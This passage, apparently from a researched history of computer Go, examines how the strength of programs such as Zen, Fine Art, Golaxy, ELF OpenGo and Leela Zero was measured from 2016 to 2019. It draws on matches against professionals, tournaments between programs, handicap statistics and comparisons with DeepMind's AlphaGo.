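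The result of a direct match can depend on whether the two programs get equal simulations or equal time. In early 2019 the Leela Zero project found that its network 204 won 65% of its games against ELF's second network when each ran 1,600 simulations a move. When Vargo gave them equal time instead, ELF won 13–7. Leela Zero's 40-block network took longer to run each simulation, so ELF could search almost twice as many positions. Vargo's test is more informative for a player with one graphics card.

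### The computing power nobody counted

Leela Zero's games were counted, but nobody knows how much computing power they took. Volunteers used whatever hardware they had, and some ran three or four clients on one machine, so there were fewer computers than clients. On one day in November 2017, 288 clients were producing games at a rate of about 57,000 a day. DeepMind's three-day run had produced nearly 30 times as many per day, with a much larger network. Pascutto could only guess at other people's computing power, but a few months later he told Shine that his project was "probably several hundred times slower" than AlphaZero.

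The number of games is also a poor measure for comparing training runs. At the same number of simulations per move, a game played by a network with 40 blocks of 256 filters takes about 27 times as much computation as one played by a network with 6 blocks of 128. Most of Leela Zero's early games came from much smaller networks, so its game count can't support a comparison with DeepMind's training graph. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, mark5000 made that comparison using the project's 11.4 million games and concluded that Leela Zero was probably close to AlphaGo Master.

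Volunteers could contribute to Leela Zero without registering, which made joining easy but problems hard to trace. SAI, a later volunteer project, required a username because some people had uploaded faulty data to Leela Zero. KataGo also requires an account and publishes each contributor's total, measured in games rather than hours on a particular graphics card.

The amount spent on Leela Zero is also hard to trace. In November 2017 yoyoma estimated that renting enough Amazon machines to repeat AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would cost about $1.2 million. Leela Zero's volunteers used their own hardware and paid for their own electricity, though some may have paid nothing. The project's instructions linked to guides for running the client on free trials of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, so Google may have covered a small part of the cost.

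## Matches against professional players

Developers and organisers arranged hundreds of games between programs and professionals from 2016 to 2018. Only such games, not self-play ratings, can show how a program would do against a professional. The conditions varied widely. Some games lasted more than six hours, while others were played online against a program under a pseudonym.

### Zen's shrinking handicap

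Before AlphaGo, the handicap that professionals gave the best programs had hardly changed in years. Each spring a professional played the top two programs from the UEC Cup in an exhibition called the Densei-sen. *Densei matches*, a record kept at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, lists handicaps of four stones in 2013 and 2014, three or four in 2015, and three in 2016. The 2017 games had no handicap.

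Zen played often enough in 2016 that its progress can be followed step by step. The table gives its games against professionals that year, mostly from the list on computer-go.info. A dash means the list gives no details.

| Date in 2016 | Opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Zen's hardware | Zen's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Ida Atsushi, 8p | 4 stones | 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | 20 cores | won |
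| 23 March | Kobayashi Koichi, 9p | 3 stones | 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | – | won by 4.5 points |
| 7 June | Takemiya Yoko, 6p | 2 stones | 60 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | – | won |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 2 stones | – | – | lost |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 3 stones | – | – | won |
| 26 July | Chou Ping-Chiang, 6p | 2 stones | – | – | won |
| 27 July | Cho Hye-yeon, 9p | 2 stones | – | – | won |
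| 23 August | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 2 stones | – | 2 processors, no graphics card | lost |
| 19–23 November | Cho Chikun, 9p | none | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | 44 cores, 4 graphics cards | lost 1–2 |
| late in the year | Ha Yongil, 6p | none | 30 seconds a move | 2 processors, 1 graphics card | won |

Some of these opponents had played Zen before at much larger handicaps. Ha had lost to it at four stones at the same festival in 2012. Takemiya's father Masaki, a 9p, had also lost at four stones that year. He was the commentator for his son's game, according to the organiser's poster, 人工知能学会's *コンピュータ囲碁 vs人間の棋士* (2016).

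Zen won three of its five games at two stones, so two stones was probably close to a fair handicap that summer. Like these games, its results against amateurs suggest that it had gained about two stones in a year. In 2015 Zen was roughly equal to 6 dan amateurs. In July 2016 it gave two stones to three players of about that level and beat them all.

Both of Zen's defeats at two stones came against Chou Chun-Hsun, whose results are a useful measure of progress because he played the same programs year after year. He beat Zen at four stones in 2015 and at two stones in 2016, when he also beat the Taiwanese program CGI at two stones. In July 2017, at a conference in Naples, he played two even games against each program and lost all four.

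The match with Cho Chikun in November 2016 was Zen's first serious test without a handicap. Cho was widely considered the best player in the world in the 1980s and was still strong, though no longer the best in Japan. According to *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (Lisy, 2016), Zen led for most of the first game but lost it through a mistake in the endgame. Zen won the second by killing a large group. In the third, it made an early mistake and never caught up. Lisy concluded that Zen was very close to top professional level but that beating such players easily was probably still difficult. Three games are too few to show much more than that, because a player exactly as strong as Cho would win at most one of them half the time.

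### Zen's even games from 2017

The World Go Championship of March 2017 gave each player three hours, with the last five minutes counted one at a time. According to CWI's *World Go Championship 2017*, Zen lost to China's Mi Yuting in 283 moves and South Korea's Park Junghwan in 347, and beat Japan's Iyama Yuta in 235. Zen lost the two longer games, which is consistent with its value network's trouble with komi and endgames. In the forum thread *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* (2017), ewan1971 relayed Michael Redmond's comment that Zen had led Iyama by ten points near the end.

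Zen did better against professionals just below that level. Three days later it beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7p, in the last Densei-sen. On 29 April it won an exhibition game against Fujisawa Rina, the holder of a major Japanese women's title (Power 2017, *The Power Report (3)*). Each side had about 45 minutes, but Fujisawa also had 30 seconds a move after that. In June Zen won one game and lost one in the Mlily Cup, a world championship that had previously admitted only humans.

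Zen's three farewell games in March and April 2018 had the same long time limit as the World Go Championship, according to Dwango's rules. Zen lost to Mi again. In *DeepZenGo to retire?*, macelee writes that other programs had put Mi's chances at only about 20% before Zen lost its lead in the endgame. Zen then beat Park, a result that Go4Go, a database of professional games, also lists. Finally, it beat Cho Chikun in under 100 moves, less than a year and a half after he had won their match.

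Zen won eight of twelve even games between March 2017 and April 2018, counting the two against Chou in Naples. It won two of five against Mi, Park and Iyama. Zen had reached professional strength by the winter of 2016–17, but never came close to winning almost every game against the best players.

### Fine Art on the Fox server

Fine Art's record is much longer than Zen's, but most of it comes from Tencent. Its 406 wins and 128 losses on Tencent's Fox server, up to 9 March 2017, put it about 200 Elo points above its average opponent. Its early games against individual players are more informative. According to Synced, Fine Art beat the account of a professional, the son of the famous player Nie Weiping, eight times in a row on 4 September 2016. It first met Ke Jie on 19 November, and they won one game each. Nine days later it beat Park Junghwan, then South Korea's top player, 5–1.

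Those results suggest that Fine Art was at least a match for the best humans online by the end of November 2016, the month Zen lost to Cho. From 14 February 2017 Tencent reported a win rate of about 90% against national and world champions, which implies a lead of about 380 Elo points. That is close to superhuman play but short of AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins, which a program with a 90% chance in each game would match about once in 550 attempts.

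Fox also made Fine Art (JueYi in Chinese) its first 10-dan player on 3 March, but Tencent owned both the program and the server. The game on 26 March was better evidence because it was played in public, in Tokyo. Fine Art beat Ichiriki in 157 moves, with an hour for each player and then a minute per move. *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo* (pookpooi, 2017) called it the program's first game against a human at a normal time limit. In its report on the UEC Cup the week before, the American Go E-Journal described both Fine Art and Zen as "of top professional level".

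By January 2018, Fine Art was too strong for games without a handicap to test it properly. After an upgrade on 10 January, it won 30 of 34 games against professionals while giving them a two-stone handicap, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie in 77 moves with the same handicap, and he conceded that it was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones.

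The series is the best early evidence of superhuman play outside DeepMind. Fine Art won 30 of 34 games (88%) while giving its opponents two stones. Allowing for chance, its true win rate in such games was probably at least 75%. A fair handicap would have produced 50%, so the program was more than two stones stronger than its typical opponent. The federation names only Ke Jie among the opponents, and the result would be weaker evidence if most of the others were low-ranked professionals. But Ke Jie had been ranked first in the world the previous May, and he said two stones only made him even with the program.

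### Golaxy and ELF OpenGo

Golaxy was one of two more programs that arrived in April 2018. It won 28 of 30 games while playing White without komi, which players usually count as a handicap of about half a stone. Its opponents included Zhou Ruiyang, Fan Tingyu and Park Junghwan, whom Sixth Tone describes as the world's top player at the time. On 27 April, Golaxy played Black against Ke Jie in a livestreamed game in Fuzhou and won in 145 moves. *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, from the program's developer, reports that it then won 40 of 41 games against other strong players.

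Neither the company nor Sixth Tone gives the time limits or hardware for the April games, but the 28–2 score supports a win rate of at least about 80% at that small handicap. The program was therefore probably superhuman by the end of the month. The evidence is less convincing than Fine Art's because giving a handicap of half a stone is much easier than giving two stones.

On 2 May 2018, Tian and Zitnick announced that Facebook's ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four South Korean professionals. Tian and colleagues later gave the final score as 20–0, with five games against each player: Kim Jiseok (ranked 3rd in the world), Shin Jinseo (5th), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). The games had no handicap and used Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5.

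The conditions favoured the humans. ELF ran on a single V100 data-centre GPU and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and it did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had unlimited time. Most games lasted three or four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and promised them considerably more if they won.

In some games, ELF's estimate of its own position suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as misreading ladders. The professionals gained an advantage each time but could not keep it until the end.

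### What a perfect score proves

A program that wins 95% of its games has about a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row, so a 20–0 record doesn't imply a 100% chance of winning. The record is more useful for estimating how weak a program could be and still have a reasonable chance of such a result.

If the program wins each game with probability p, its chance of winning all n games is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on p:

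p = 0.05^(1/n).

For a program that wins all 14 of its games, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its win rate is 0.807. A program with a lower win rate would win all 14 less than once in twenty attempts. Under the Elo formula, this bound corresponds to a minimum lead of about 250 points over its opponents.

| Perfect score | Lower bound on win rate | Minimum lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 55% | 35 |
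| 14–0 | 81% | 250 |
| 20–0 | 86% | 320 |
| 60–0 | 95% | 515 |

Facebook's six extra games therefore raised the bound by only about 70 points. A program would need 59 wins in a row to prove a 95% win rate by this standard, and few professionals would have the patience to play that many games.

Golaxy won 40 of 41 games, which gives a lower bound of about 89% on its win rate. This is higher than ELF's 86%, even though ELF won every game, because Golaxy played more games. But the company does not give the conditions of those games, and the calculation accounts only for chance, not for tired opponents or unreported losses.

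The 86% bound also assumes that the games were independent and the opponents equally strong. ELF played its 20 games against only four people. It beat Kim, the highest-ranked of them, 5–0, which alone shows little more than that ELF was the favourite. Combining the games makes sense because all four players were strong and none won a game, but a bound of 86% against them is not quite the same as one against the best player in the world.

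### Reading the records with care

Fast games favor programs, which can search thousands of positions in a few seconds, while a human may need minutes to read out a difficult fight. Zen reached 9 dan in quick games on KGS two months before it lost its match against Cho, in which each player had two hours per game. Most of Fine Art's record comes from online games whose time limits Tencent did not report, so the record may overstate the program's strength at a slow pace. This objection does not apply to ELF's games.

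A professional who meets an unknown account online has little reason to spend hours on the game. Even in a formal match, a player may not try to exploit every chance. When Park resigned against Zen in April 2018, Uberdude thought he was being kind, since Zen was known for losing games it had been winning, though Zen's lead of about 15 points would have been hard to lose. Facebook offered a bonus for winning, a simple remedy that other companies could have copied.

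**Selective reporting.** Tencent counted its 90% win rate from 14 February 2017 and its two-stone games from the upgrade of 10 January 2018. Counting from an upgrade is a reasonable way to measure the new version, but a company could also review its results and start the count at the beginning of a good run, and outsiders couldn't tell. Zen's record is more trustworthy in this respect because organisers announced its main matches in advance and its defeats were public. Facebook released its match logs, but it might never have announced the games if ELF had lost several.

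According to computer-go.info, someone who plays the same program many times can learn its weaknesses and gain an advantage of nine stones or more, though this advantage shrank from 2008, when programs adopted Monte Carlo methods and their moves became less predictable. The effect can still matter in a short match. According to Lisy, Cho opened his first game against Zen in a way he had probably never tried before, hoping to confuse it. Chou Chun-Hsun's long experience with Zen may also help explain why he could still give it two stones in 2016 when others could not.

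Quick games and indifferent opponents make a program look too strong, while experienced opponents can make it look too weak. Ordinary human play can also fail to expose a program's weaknesses. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, a program trained to exploit such weaknesses won 3.5% of its games against ELF's later network, which also searched 80,000 positions a move. None of the four professionals had won a game against the earlier version.

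### The ceiling, and how handicaps raise it

Once a program beats nearly everyone, games against people can no longer measure its progress. Facebook AI Research (2019), for example, reported that ELF's retrained network of 2019 beat the version with the 20–0 record in 60% of their games, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Tian and colleagues put the lead at about 150 points, which predicts a 70% win rate. Either lead would be clear after a few hundred games between the networks but almost impossible to detect in games against people.

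Suppose the older version was 600 points stronger than a professional and the newer one 750 points stronger. The older would win 97% of its even games and the newer 99%. Over 20 games, each would probably go undefeated, with chances of 54% and 77%.

Handicap stones make the difference between the two versions easier to detect by bringing their scores closer to 50%. DeepMind estimated that one amateur rank, or about one stone, is worth 230 Elo points. If the professional receives two stones, the versions' leads shrink to 140 and 290 points, and their expected scores fall to 69% and 84%. A hundred games with each version would usually be enough to tell them apart, while games without a handicap would take about nine times as many for the same reliability.

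The conversion from stones to Elo points is approximate. DeepMind's estimate comes from amateurs, and an extra stone is worth more to a professional, who wastes less of its value. A handicap can also make a program play below its normal strength. A network trained on even games evaluates its position as behind at the start of a two-stone game, and it may choose risky moves that a patient player would avoid. Fine Art's 30 wins therefore reflect both its skill at giving handicaps and its general playing strength.

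Handicap results also depend on the strength of the human player. After Fine Art beat Ke Jie while giving him two stones, AlphaGo's programmer Aja Huang wrote that Master had given him four stones and beaten him in slow games. But Huang is a strong amateur, not a professional like Ke Jie, so the difference in handicap doesn't show which program was better.

In December 2019, Lee Sedol played his farewell match, a best-of-three series against NHN's HanDol that used handicaps to keep the contest interesting. He won the first game with a two-stone advantage and lost the second without a handicap, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020). HanDol won the deciding game in 181 moves.

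## Tournaments between programs, 2016 to 2019

Once programs could beat almost every professional, only other programs were strong enough to test them. From 2016 to 2019, organisers in Japan and China ran tournaments for programs built by companies, universities and hobbyists. The results show who had a strong program and when, but they are less reliable as a ranking because most events decided their titles in a few games.

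The table lists the main events. A dash means that the figure or placing is unclear.

| Date | Event | Entrants | Winner | Runner-up | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 March 2016 | 9th UEC Cup, Tokyo | 32 | Zen | DarkForest | – |
| 18–19 March 2017 | 10th UEC Cup, Tokyo | 29 or 30 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo | Rayn |
| 16–17 August 2017 | 1st World AI Go Open, Ordos | 12 | DeepZenGo | CGI | Fine Art |
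| 9–10 December 2017 | AI Ryusei, Tokyo | 17 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo | Tianrang |
| 27–28 April 2018 | World AI tournament, Fuzhou | 8 | PhoenixGo | Fine Art | Leela Zero |
| June and July 2018 | Tencent competition | 11 | Fine Art | Golaxy | – |
| 13–15 August 2018 | 2nd World AI Go Open, Nanning | – | Golaxy | AQ | Octopus |
| 15–16 December 2018 | AI Ryusei, Tokyo | 14 | Golaxy | Rn | LeYouAI |
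| 21–25 August 2019 | 3rd World AI Go Open, Rizhao | 14 | Fine Art | Golaxy | HanDol |
| December 2019 | 11th UEC Cup | – | Golaxy | Globis-AQZ | – |

Sources differ slightly on the number of entrants in two tournaments. For AI Ryusei 2017, computer-go.info lists 18 and Power lists 17. The difference is probably GNU Go, an old free program that the organisers added, under their rules, whenever the number of entrants was odd.

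### From server events to sponsored championships

The regular competition for Go programs had been a series of small tournaments on KGS, usually held once a month. In the first half of 2011, each monthly event drew 12 to 16 programs, according to computer-go.info. In 2017, none of the six KGS events had more than six entrants, and Zen won five of them. Only two programs entered the *September 2017 SLOW bot tournament* on KGS, which gave each program almost four hours a game.

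Sponsored events with prize money became the most important tournaments. CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, sponsored the first World AI Go Open, which the International Go Federation hosted in Ordos, Inner Mongolia. The winner received 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo stopped running the UEC Cup after March 2017, and a Japanese Go and shogi television channel became the main sponsor of a successor, AI Ryusei. Its first prize was 300,000 yen, less than $3,000. The UEC Cup returned at the end of 2019. Developers could still use CGOS for routine testing.

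The centre of competition also moved to China. Four of the 12 programs in Ordos were Chinese, compared with eight of the 14 in Rizhao two years later.

The number of entrants is a poor guide to the number of strong programs. OracleWQ, one of the Chinese entrants in Ordos, kept losing groups on the edge of the board and lost all five of its games. Uberdude judged it weaker than 20 kyu, a beginner's level. It also distorted the standings, because only some programs got an easy win against it.

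### How the leaders changed

Zen won the UEC Cup in March 2016, and DarkForest came second. A year later Fine Art, then about twelve months old, won all 11 of its games. Quartz reported that two of those wins were against DeepZenGo and that DarkForest and Crazy Stone also took part. In *The Power Report* (2017), Power attributed a dramatic rise in the overall level of Go programs to AlphaGo's success and the spread of deep learning.

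DeepZenGo stayed competitive for longer than the other established programs. It won in Ordos and came second at AI Ryusei in December 2017, but did not play in the Fuzhou tournament four months later. South Korea's DolBaram fell further, from winning a nine-program event in Beijing in November 2015 to finishing ninth of 11 in June 2018. From December 2017 on, Chinese programs won every event in the table.

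PhoenixGo won a tournament in Fuzhou in April 2018, six months after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper. It was the first winner known to have followed the paper's method. Leela Zero, which also followed it, came third. The finalists at AI Ryusei, held seven weeks after the paper's publication, were Fine Art and DeepZenGo, which both predated the paper.

Fine Art won all five of its games in the preliminary rounds, including one against PhoenixGo and one against Leela Zero. PhoenixGo then won at least the first two games of the final. Uberdude posted these results live in Vargo's thread *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* (2018), but his posts end before the final score. PhoenixGo's title shows that a team working from DeepMind's paper could compete with the program that had dominated the previous year, but not that PhoenixGo was stronger than Fine Art.

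Golaxy finished fourth in the first stage of Tencent's competition in June 2018, reached the final in July and won the tournament in Nanning in August. Fine Art did not play in Nanning, as Uberdude (2018) noted in *2nd World AI Open Tournament*, so Golaxy's win did not show which of the two was better. In the Nanning final, Golaxy won three of the first four games against AQ and lost the second by half a point. Go4Go lists a fifth game, also won by Golaxy, under the Tencent competition, but the players and date match the Nanning final. If the game belongs there, the final score was 4–1.

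### The upset in Ordos

Fine Art was the favourite at the August 2017 tournament in Ordos but finished third. Five rounds in the Swiss system, which pairs programs with similar scores, reduced the field from 12 to eight. After that, one loss ended a program's chance of the title.

CGI, the Taiwanese university program, won all five of its Swiss games, including those against DeepZenGo and Fine Art. Fine Art won its other four games, beating DeepZenGo in one of them, and DeepZenGo won three. Fine Art and DeepZenGo met again in the semi-final.

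Uberdude described that game in *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*, a thread started by kris. Playing Black, Fine Art tried to rescue two stones that were close to capture in the centre. The white groups around them were rather weak, and Uberdude expected the black stones to be hard to kill. DeepZenGo tried to kill them anyway, and the rest of the game was a fight over that group. A hundred moves later the group was dead. One of the surrounding white groups had been reduced to a single eye, which is normally fatal, but it survived by winning a capturing race against the black stones inside it. Five months earlier Liu had said that Fine Art was much better at capturing races than many other programs.

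Uberdude thought Fine Art's rescue attempt might have succeeded if it had first strengthened its position with a few moves outside. The game therefore depended on the timing of that attempt. A single game is weak evidence of how often Fine Art made this kind of mistake.

CGI lost the final to DeepZenGo because of a serious mistake at move 203. In *China comes second in first World AI Go Open*, Gong and Guo report that CGI had killed ten of DeepZenGo's stones and that most spectators thought CGI was ahead in the first half. Over the Swiss rounds and the knockout, CGI won seven games and lost one, a better record than DeepZenGo's six wins and two losses. I-Chen Wu, CGI's developer, said afterwards that Fine Art was "definitely the strongest among the three".

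The other games of 2017 support Wu's view, though not conclusively. Fine Art and DeepZenGo met twice at the UEC Cup, twice in Ordos and twice at AI Ryusei, and Fine Art won every game except the semi-final. If the two programs were equally strong, Fine Art would still win at least five of six games about 11% of the time.

Suppose that Fine Art really did win five games in six against any opponent it might meet in the knockout. To win the title it needed three wins in a row, and its chance of that was

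(5/6)³ ≈ 0.58.

So even a clear favourite would have failed to win a tournament about four times in ten. The same program would win a best-of-seven match against one opponent about 98% of the time. Longer matches help the favourite less when the programs are closer in strength. A program that wins 60% of its games would win a best-of-seven match about 71% of the time.

Later organisers used longer finals. In July 2018 Fine Art beat Golaxy 7–0. From that result, the method used for matches against professionals gives a lower bound of about 65% on its win rate. In Rizhao it won the final 4–1. A program would win at least four games out of five against an equal opponent 19% of the time, so this result alone doesn't establish the "overwhelming strength" that Power (2019) saw in it in *The Power Report*. Fine Art won eleven of the twelve games in the two finals, which leaves little doubt that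 it was usually the better program, although both programs had changed in the year between the finals.

### Open programs against closed ones

Leela Zero's fourth place in Rizhao in August 2019 is the most useful result for comparing open programs with closed ones. Three closed programs finished ahead of it: Tencent's Fine Art, Golaxy and NHN's HanDol. Ten finished behind it, including Globis-AQZ, Japan's main hope, which placed third in the first stage but fifth overall.

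Leela Zero's placing does not show how far it was behind the leaders. Uberdude (2019) wrote in *2019 China Securities Cup World AI Open* that it had apparently lost its semi-final to Golaxy. He thought Golaxy was generally stronger, but not by enough to be right every time the two programs disagreed about a position. He did not know how much computing power each program had used.

A program could place fourth against other programs and still be superhuman. By early 2019 Leela Zero was roughly level with ELF's second network, which was stronger than the one that had beaten four professionals 20–0. Openly released programs had therefore reached superhuman strength, even though several companies still had better programs.

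Leela Zero had also stayed near the top for 16 months while its rivals improved. After finishing third in Fuzhou, it won six of seven games in the first stage of Tencent's competition in June 2018, losing only to Fine Art. ELF OpenGo came third, ahead of Golaxy on tiebreak. The Leela Zero team used an unofficial 40-block network, while the network the project then offered as its best had 15 blocks. Leela Zero's result showed what volunteers could build from the project's games, but it slightly overstated the strength of the version an ordinary user was running.

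In the next stage, the top eight programs played each other twice on Fox, and Leela Zero missed the top four. Fine Art, Golaxy, AQ and ELF qualified. In the semi-finals, Fine Art beat AQ 3–0, but Golaxy needed all five games to beat ELF. Facebook had released ELF for free, and in the summer of 2018 it could almost match Golaxy, which won the World AI Go Open that August.

By December 2018 it was no longer easy to sort entrants into open and closed programs. Rn, the runner-up at AI Ryusei, combined its own search with Leela Zero's network, as Pascutto pointed out in the mailing-list thread *AI Ryusei 2018 result* (Yamashita, 2018). Leela Zero had trained for a different komi from the tournament's, a problem DeepZenGo had also had in 2017, and Rn used playouts to compensate. Rn's developer, Kensuke Matsuzaki, confirmed this and said that playouts did not seem to help when the komi matched.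 Yamashita's own program, Natsukaze, which came fourth, had trained on 700,000 Leela Zero games. The organisers gave their creativity award to BSK, whose network had learned from 5,000 games played by its author.

This trend continued after 2019. *Go AI World Championship 2020* reports that six of the top eight programs used KataGo's code or networks, including one entered under the name LeelaZero. The other two were Golaxy, which won, and MyrtleGo, the runner-up.

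### Unequal hardware and different conditions

The organisers did not give programs equal computing power. The UEC Cup had once required entrants to bring their own machines and limited them to 1,000 watts, enough for perhaps a few dozen processor cores and a few graphics cards. By 2017 they could connect to a remote computer, according to *Games from 10th UEC Cup*. DeepZenGo ran on a server with two processors and four Titan X cards. Nobody outside Tencent knew what hardware Fine Art used, so it is unclear how much of its victory was due to the program and how much to the hardware.

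The differences in hardware may have been larger in Tencent's competition. In *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June* (Yamashita, 2018), Kyle Biedermann wrote that Leela Zero was using six GTX 1080 Ti cards and ELF only one GPU. He also passed on a rumour that Fine Art had an 80-block network. AQ's developer said he had tripled his program's computing power against Leela Zero, and AQ then beat Leela Zero to a place in the semi-finals. The results show which teams brought the strongest combination of program and machine, but not which program would play best on a home computer.

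Operators caused some errors too. In Bonobo's thread *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition* (2018), Uberdude reported that people relaying some of the moves by hand had clicked on the wrong point. Leela Zero lost one game against ELF after a forcing move landed one point to the left of where it would have worked. Uberdude did not establish whether the program or an operator misplaced it. In another game, ELF kept playing after its stones were dead, and a human referee had to end the game.

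Time limits ranged from 30 minutes for all of a program's moves at AI Ryusei 2017 to an hour plus ten periods of 40 seconds in Rizhao. Tencent allowed 40 minutes plus ten periods of 30 seconds. Larger networks search more slowly, so a different limit could change which program was better, and ratings from one event are only a rough guide to strength at another.

Scoring rules also affected results. At AI Ryusei 2017, Fine Art lost a preliminary game to Maru, a much weaker program that finished tenth. The tournament used Japanese rules, under which players lose a point for placing a stone in their own territory, whereas under Chinese rules such moves usually don't change the score. Fine Art kept filling in its own territory at the end of the game and lost its lead. In *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10*, Uberdude found it funny that a program could easily beat top professionals but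 not pass as well as a 25 kyu player. Fine Art won the tournament the next day.

Tencent had an interest in the results of its own competition, which it ran partly on its own server and which its program Fine Art won. The ELF entry was apparently a copy that Fox had already been running online, so Tencent may also have operated one of Fine Art's rivals. In Fuzhou, both finalists came from Tencent. There is no evidence that Tencent manipulated either event, and Fine Art also won in Tokyo and Rizhao, where Tencent was not the host. But results are stronger evidence of a program's strength when the organiser has not entered a program itself.

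### Why AlphaGo never took part

AlphaGo did not enter any of these tournaments, and DeepMind does not seem to have said why. In March 2017 Quartz asked DeepMind and Tencent whether they planned a match between AlphaGo and Fine Art, but neither had replied when it published its article. Uberdude, an outsider, guessed in *Games from 10th UEC Cup* that DeepMind had little to gain because everyone expected AlphaGo to win, and that the company managed its public appearances carefully. He thought Fine Art's rise might make a victory less certain.

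Other programs had few opportunities to play AlphaGo in public. DeepMind announced in May 2017 that the games against Ke Jie and other professionals in China that month would be AlphaGo's last matches. Only the first two tournaments in the table took place before then. PhoenixGo, Golaxy, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all appeared after AlphaGo retired, so none of them could have played it in public.

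As a result, a tournament victory between 2016 and 2019 shows only that a program was the best of those that entered. The clearest example is the UEC Cup of March 2016, which Zen won five days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol. Zen still needed three handicap stones to beat a 9-dan professional at the time.

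## Measuring the lag behind DeepMind

AlphaGo's only recorded games against outside programs were DeepMind's own early tests, so nobody can measure directly how far behind the later programs were. When Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, Uberdude warned in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that it would not be clear when another program surpassed AlphaGo. Any estimate must rely on something AlphaGo and the later program share, such as a human opponent, a set of games, a rating scale or a training method.

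### Opponents in common

In November 2016, after Zen lost its match with Cho Chikun 2–1, pookpooi estimated in *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)* that Zen was about as strong as the single-machine version of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A friend of his disagreed, arguing that because Cho was much stronger than Fan Hui, only the larger, distributed version could have won a game against him. DeepMind rated the two versions about 250 points apart, so the estimate of Zen's strength varied by more than an amateur rank depending on how one rated Cho.

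By 2018, official games against top professionals could no longer show even roughly whether Master or ELF was stronger, because each had won all of those it played.

Weaker programs can also serve as the common opponent, but the results depend heavily on the choice of program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) includes estimates of the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations a move and had never played a human or KataGo. A chain of results through Pachi gave it 3,813 points on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professionals, where the world's best player then had 3,845. A chain through Pachi with a longer search gave 3,419, about the level of the top 100, and one through GNU Go gave 3,174, about the top 300. A chain through AlphaGo Lee put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol.

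These estimates for one program differ by up to 640 points. The chains of comparisons behind them are unreliable because the rating gaps between the compared programs are so large. AlphaZero's lead over Pachi was 1,868 points, which means Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, too few for any match to measure the gap directly.

### Judging AlphaGo by its games

DeepMind published many of AlphaGo's games, so anyone can check them for mistakes with a later engine. This works best for the version that played Lee Sedol. In *Bot strength*, a forum thread from September 2020, one contributor judged that Leela Zero and KataGo, running tens of thousands of simulations a move, were already stronger than that version. He admitted he had no solid proof, but where the engines preferred different moves from AlphaGo's, he found their continuations convincing. DeepMind's own teaching tool also matched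 Leela Zero's assessment that one of AlphaGo's moves in the second game was an overplay.

Changes in style supported the same conclusion. AlphaGo Lee tended to protect a certain weak point with a loose "hanging" connection. Leela Zero and AlphaGo Zero had both done the same before shifting toward a solid one. In *How strong is Leela Zero compared to AlphaGo?*, Kirby had already wondered whether this habit meant that AlphaGo was at an earlier stage of the same development.

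The method becomes circular when the engine judging the moves may be no stronger than the player. In *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms*, forum members looked at the opening of a game that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. Neither Leela Zero nor the other modern engines had considered one of the moves, but once it was on the board, Leela Zero rated it 0.3% better than its own choice. AlphaGo Zero may have searched more deeply, or the two moves may be practically equal. Another member objected to assuming that AlphaGo Zero is stronger when that was the question under discussion.

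Assuming that the modern engine is stronger has the same flaw. According to University of Alberta lecture slides (2024), no human or computer knows perfect play in the opening or middle game, and exact answers exist only for some endgames. Outside those endgames, an engine's count of AlphaGo Zero's "mistakes" only measures how often AlphaGo Zero's moves differ from the engine's own choices.

In *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) proposed a measure that needs no opponent. It tracks how much search improves on a network's own choice of moves, since search has less to correct when the network is better. Outsiders can't apply it to AlphaGo because it requires running the network, and DeepMind kept AlphaGo's weights private.

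### Reading DeepMind's ratings

DeepMind's published ratings and those on the goratings.org scale are only roughly comparable, even though both use results against humans, so they can't measure the lag precisely. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts KataGo's 2022 network, also without search, at about 2,738 on the goratings.org scale. Taken literally, these figures make DeepMind's 2017 network more than 300 points stronger than KataGo's, but the paper's appendix concludes that the latest KataGo is probably the stronger program.

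Even ratings on DeepMind's own scale can mislead when the programs had different amounts of time per move. Uberdude, in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, put the AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days at 4,350, reading from a graph because the paper gives no figure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives about 4,500, based on the same paper. Uberdude reasoned that AlphaZero, which won 61% of its games against that version, must still be weaker than Master at 4,858. But the graph shows ratings at 0.4 seconds a move, while Silver and colleagues rated Master at 5 seconds. More time makes a program stronger, so comparing these ratings exaggerates Master's lead.

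In the same thread, John Fairbairn tried to convert DeepMind's ratings into handicap stones and estimated that the best human would need nine against AlphaGo Zero. Uberdude compared this to "converting apples to volts". He recalled that Leela Zero had decisively beaten one professional in an even game and when giving her two stones, then lost easily when giving her three.

### Copying the recipe

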